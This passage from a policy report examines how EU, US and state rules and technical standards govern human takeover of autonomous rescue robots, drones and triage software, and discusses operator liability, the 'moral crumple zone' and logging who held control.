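A manufacturer could therefore put a warning about automation bias in the manual without making operators any better at catching errors. A regulator would have grounds to object because oversight must be effective, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that a person must catch and no minimum time to respond. Another part of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

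### Which rescue systems Article 14 covers

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems and will not apply directly to the software that drives most rescue robots. In July 2026, the European Union adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which leaves AI in machinery mainly to the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must add matching requirements to that regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety organisation, points out that the protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

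A self-driving fire robot sold in the EU in February 2027 will therefore need a supervisory function where relevant, but the rule on over-reliance will not yet apply to it. The Omnibus likewise requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it makes aviation rules, instead of applying Article 14 directly to aircraft.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will apply directly from 2 December 2027 to AI systems with certain sensitive uses. The list of these uses on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes dispatching emergency services, setting priorities for dispatching them, and triaging emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count search and rescue organisations as emergency services.

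The draft guidelines give an example very close to disaster robotics. A system combines data from human responders, autonomous rescue robots, drones and other sensors to show an incident commander the casualties' locations and body temperatures. It falls within the listed uses because it is linked to triage, but the Commission would exempt it from the high-risk rules because it presents facts without evaluating them to decide which casualties take priority.

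If the same software ranked the casualties by urgency, the reason for the exemption would no longer hold, and Article 14 would probably apply. Having a person approve the ranking would not avoid the rules because, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk. Treating ranking differently is sensible, but it overlooks mapping errors. A map that omits a casualty affects who gets help as much as a bad ranking does, and the commander may be less likely to question it.

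Fire services may also wait years for compliant systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities. Under the Omnibus, the grace period for a model already on the market also covers new units of that model if its design has not changed. A fire service could therefore buy a newly made but non-compliant triage system in 2029.

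Under Article 46, reproduced in SpringLex (2024), civil protection authorities may use a high-risk system without prior authorisation in an emergency that threatens lives, provided they request authorisation during or soon after the use. This exception doesn't remove the need for competent oversight. A crew that unpacks an unapproved system during an earthquake will probably have had little practice with it.

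### US drone rules

Most small civil drones in the United States fly under Part 107 of the federal aviation rules. The pilot must normally keep the drone in sight, may not fly more than one at once without a waiver, and must be able to direct the aircraft well enough to comply with the rules. Part 107 does not require a joystick, so a pilot who can tell a mapping drone to hold, land or change its route may have enough control.

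In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, which would make it routine to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. Badgi (2026) writes in *Beyond Line of Sight* that Part 108 could transform emergency response if the safety design is right. The proposal relies on highly automated drones with simplified controls. A "flight coordinator" would monitor the flight and step in when needed, but would not need to be able to steer by hand. Much of the responsibility would move from an individual pilot to the organisation that runs the flights.

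The final rule could differ. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, with a deadline that month. For now, a fire department that wants to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight needs a waiver or another form of FAA authorisation.

The proposal is reasonable for a drone that maps a neighbourhood in empty airspace. It suits a drone inside a damaged building less well, because the pilot may have to steer around an unmapped hanging cable. FAA rules generally do not govern flights inside buildings, so a department would have to write its own rule about manual control there.

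### California and Texas rules for driverless cars

California and Texas have rules for when driverless cars get in the way of emergency crews. California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, has required companies to keep a telephone line for emergency officials since July 2026. Each car without a human operator on board also needs a two-way voice link to a remote person. Officials can send the company an electronic message marking an area to avoid, and within two minutes the company must direct its cars to leave or stay out of it.

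Texas Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires companies to explain to emergency services how to reach a support specialist and how to move a vehicle off the road. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that new regulations will require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight, after robotaxis blocked first responders.

These rules address a problem from the San Francisco blackout, when city officials struggled to reach Waymo. They help only if enough people answer the telephone line and the cars can still move when ordered to leave an area. The California and Texas rules protect emergency crews from companies' vehicles, but they set no similar duties for a fire department's own robot, even if it blocks the same street.

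### Where fire and rescue robots fall

The table shows the main rules for five machines or programs that might be present at one fire.

| Machine or software | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked fire robot | Machinery Regulation from January 2027, with AI requirements by August 2028 | No federal design rules specifically on takeover |
| Robot specially designed for police | National rules | No federal design rules specifically on takeover |
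| Fire service drone | Mostly national rules | Part 107 or another FAA authorisation |
| Software that ranks casualties | AI Act, with Article 14 applying from December 2027 to new models | No direct equivalent of Article 14 |
| Driverless taxi near the scene | Vehicle approval and national traffic rules | State rules, such as those in California and Texas |

European fire service drones can fall outside both EU machinery law and EU aviation law. The Machinery Regulation excludes most aircraft, and the EU's main aviation law excludes aircraft while they are fighting fires or doing search and rescue for a public authority, unless a country chooses to apply it. A German fire service and a French one could therefore have different duties when flying the same drone.

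In the United States, a department that buys a tracked robot has to put most of its takeover requirements in the purchase contract. A large city may have the expertise to write and test those requirements, but a small volunteer department probably doesn't.

### Standards for remote stopping

Technical standards fill in some of the details. They are usually voluntary, but if a manufacturer follows a standard officially recognised under an EU law, its machine is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

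IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop:

- A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately.
- A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power.
- A category 2 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

Under ISO 13850, the general standard for emergency stops, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 1 suits robots that need to brake before losing power, but neither category suits a drone in the air.

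IEC 62745 covers wireless controls, including what happens when the signal fails, and ISO 13849-1 helps designers decide how reliable a safety function needs to be. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, and ISO 17757 covers autonomous earth-moving and mining machines. A fire robot's manufacturer can borrow from all four, but none was written for a collapsing building where the safest place keeps changing.

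ASTM International publishes tests for response robots, which measure abilities such as climbing stairs and keeping radio contact. These tests help buyers compare robots but do not show whether a surprised operator can take over in time. Mavridou and colleagues found that requirements for human-robot teams are scattered across separate standards, reports and papers, with no common framework. A manufacturer can therefore meet every standard it has chosen without testing the handover.

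### Who answers for a failed takeover

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving itself down a staircase when its software misidentifies a worker's leg as a cable. The software alerts the operator, who takes over too late, and the robot crushes the leg. Courts have decided few such cases, so general rules on negligence and defective products would mostly determine who pays.

A court would judge the operator by what a reasonable person with the same training could have done, seeing the same picture and having the same few seconds to act. Employers usually pay for careless mistakes that employees make at work, but the operator could still face discipline, or prosecution if the carelessness was extreme.

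The incident commander would be responsible for sending a self-driving robot onto an escape route, or for approving an override there. The agency would be responsible for poor training, too few operators, or a crew that had been awake for 24 hours. These failures can matter more than the operator's last command, but they are harder to see in a video of the accident.

California law generally protects public bodies and their employees from liability for injuries caused in fighting fires or by the condition of firefighting equipment. The law excepts some motor vehicle accidents, and it is unclear whether a tracked robot on a staircase would count as a motor vehicle. Such immunity lets commanders make quick decisions without fear of a lawsuit, but gives the agency less financial reason to test its fallback.

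The manufacturer would be liable for a defect in the robot, which could include an alert that comes too late to use. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the software was defective, the worker could claim full compensation from the manufacturer even though the operator was slow, because another party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim.

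In the United States, product liability law varies by state, and a manufacturer can often argue that the user caused or contributed to the injury. If the fire department is immune from suit, the manufacturer is the obvious party to sue, and it would likely defend itself by blaming the operator.

A casualty whom the robot drove past would have a harder case to prove than someone it hit. The casualty would have to show that the robot should have found them and that rescuers would then have reached them in time to prevent the injury. Failures to find casualties may therefore lead to few lawsuits, even if they cause more harm than collisions.

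### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares the blamed operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. But blaming the operator, the nearest human, protects the technology and its makers at that person's expense.

Elish gives the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as one example. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misunderstood what was happening and made the accident worse, and early accounts focused on their mistakes. A robot operator would be in the same position if the screen showed "stopped" because the software had sent a stop command, but the tracks were still moving.

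A road accident shows how the law can treat someone expected to take over from an automated system. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It alerted the safety driver 0.2 seconds before the impact. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

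The case also supports the best reply to Elish, that the nearest human is sometimes at fault. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and an attentive driver might have seen Herzberg in time without an alert. If designers took all the blame for every missed error, operators would have less reason to pay attention.

But the investigators also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its safety drivers and failing to guard against automation complacency. The company could have expected the driver's inattention. A fair judgement can hold both responsible, according to what each could have done and when.

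### When a human overseer makes a bad system look acceptable

Ben Green, a researcher in technology policy, reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people generally cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies can legitimise faulty systems, because the promise of a human check makes officials and the public less worried about the software.

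As with CLARKE's road labels, a promise of human checking could hide that the software isn't ready. Green would therefore require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could review this evidence before the agency adopted the system.

There are good reasons not to apply Green's conclusion to every robot. The policies mostly concern decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit or stays in jail before trial. An official may never find out whether such a decision was right, whereas a robot operator can often see that a robot is stuck. People have also rescued robot missions in ways that software could not, as at the German chemical plant.

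These replies are strongest when the operator can see a failure and has time to respond. They are much weaker when a casualty is missing from a map, because the operator then has no more feedback than Green's officials. Agencies can also gather the evidence Green demands without delaying a rescue, by testing the robot and its operators in drills before an emergency.

### What a fair duty would require

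Holding an operator responsible for a takeover is fair only if the operator could have succeeded. At a minimum, that requires enough time, the right information and the authority to act.

The operator's time to respond runs from when the alert appears on their screen to the last moment a command would still work. In the loading dock example, the operator has 7.5 seconds but needs 10.5, so it would be unfair to blame them for the fall.

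A manufacturer should set the time limit by testing trained, somewhat tired operators without warning, and should allow for the slower ones. If the robot can't provide that much time, it must protect itself first. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a similar approach to self-driving cars that can request a takeover. The person must get enough time to prepare, and the car must deal safely with the situation if they don't respond.

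The operator needs the right information, including what the robot was doing, why it requested help and how old the picture is. The operator also needs the authority to stop the robot without permission, and needs to know who can approve a riskier override. Operators should also be able to refuse another robot when those already running take up all of their attention. An operator who has to accept every robot the agency assigns cannot fairly be held responsible for all of them.

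These conditions don't excuse an operator who ignores an alert to watch a film. The people who could have changed the conditions are also responsible. That is usually the manufacturer if the operator had too little time to take over, and it is the agency if the operator had six robots and no break.

### Recording who held control

Courts and investigators can apply this standard only if they have a good record of the event. Murphy and Woods's first law already called for recorders like an aircraft's black box. German road law provides a more specific model. It requires cars with highly automated driving to store the time and position whenever control passes between the driver and the system or the system requests a takeover.

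A log that records only who held control could make the moral crumple zone worse. Suppose the operator at the loading dock accepts control after 9.5 seconds, half a second before the robot goes over the edge. The log would correctly show that a human was in control when it fell. It must also record when the software detected the edge, when the alert appeared, what the operator could see, and when each command was sent and arrived.

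The log should also record which protections someone lifted, who approved lifting them, how many other robots the operator was supervising and how long the operator had been on duty. The robot and the control station need synchronised clocks, since an error of one second could change who appears to be at fault. Each should keep a copy of the log, because a fire could destroy the robot.

The Machinery Regulation requires part of such a record. Autonomous machines with safety software that can change its own behaviour must allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the data must remain available for one year. This requirement exists only so that the manufacturer can demonstrate compliance when a national authority asks. It does not by itself give the fire service, the operator or an injured person access to the data, so the fire service should secure access in the purchase contract.

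Operators may reasonably fear that managers will use detailed logs to punish small mistakes, and might then avoid reporting problems or switch off the recorder. An agency could reserve the full log for accidents and, with names removed, for training. It could also let operators see any record used against them.
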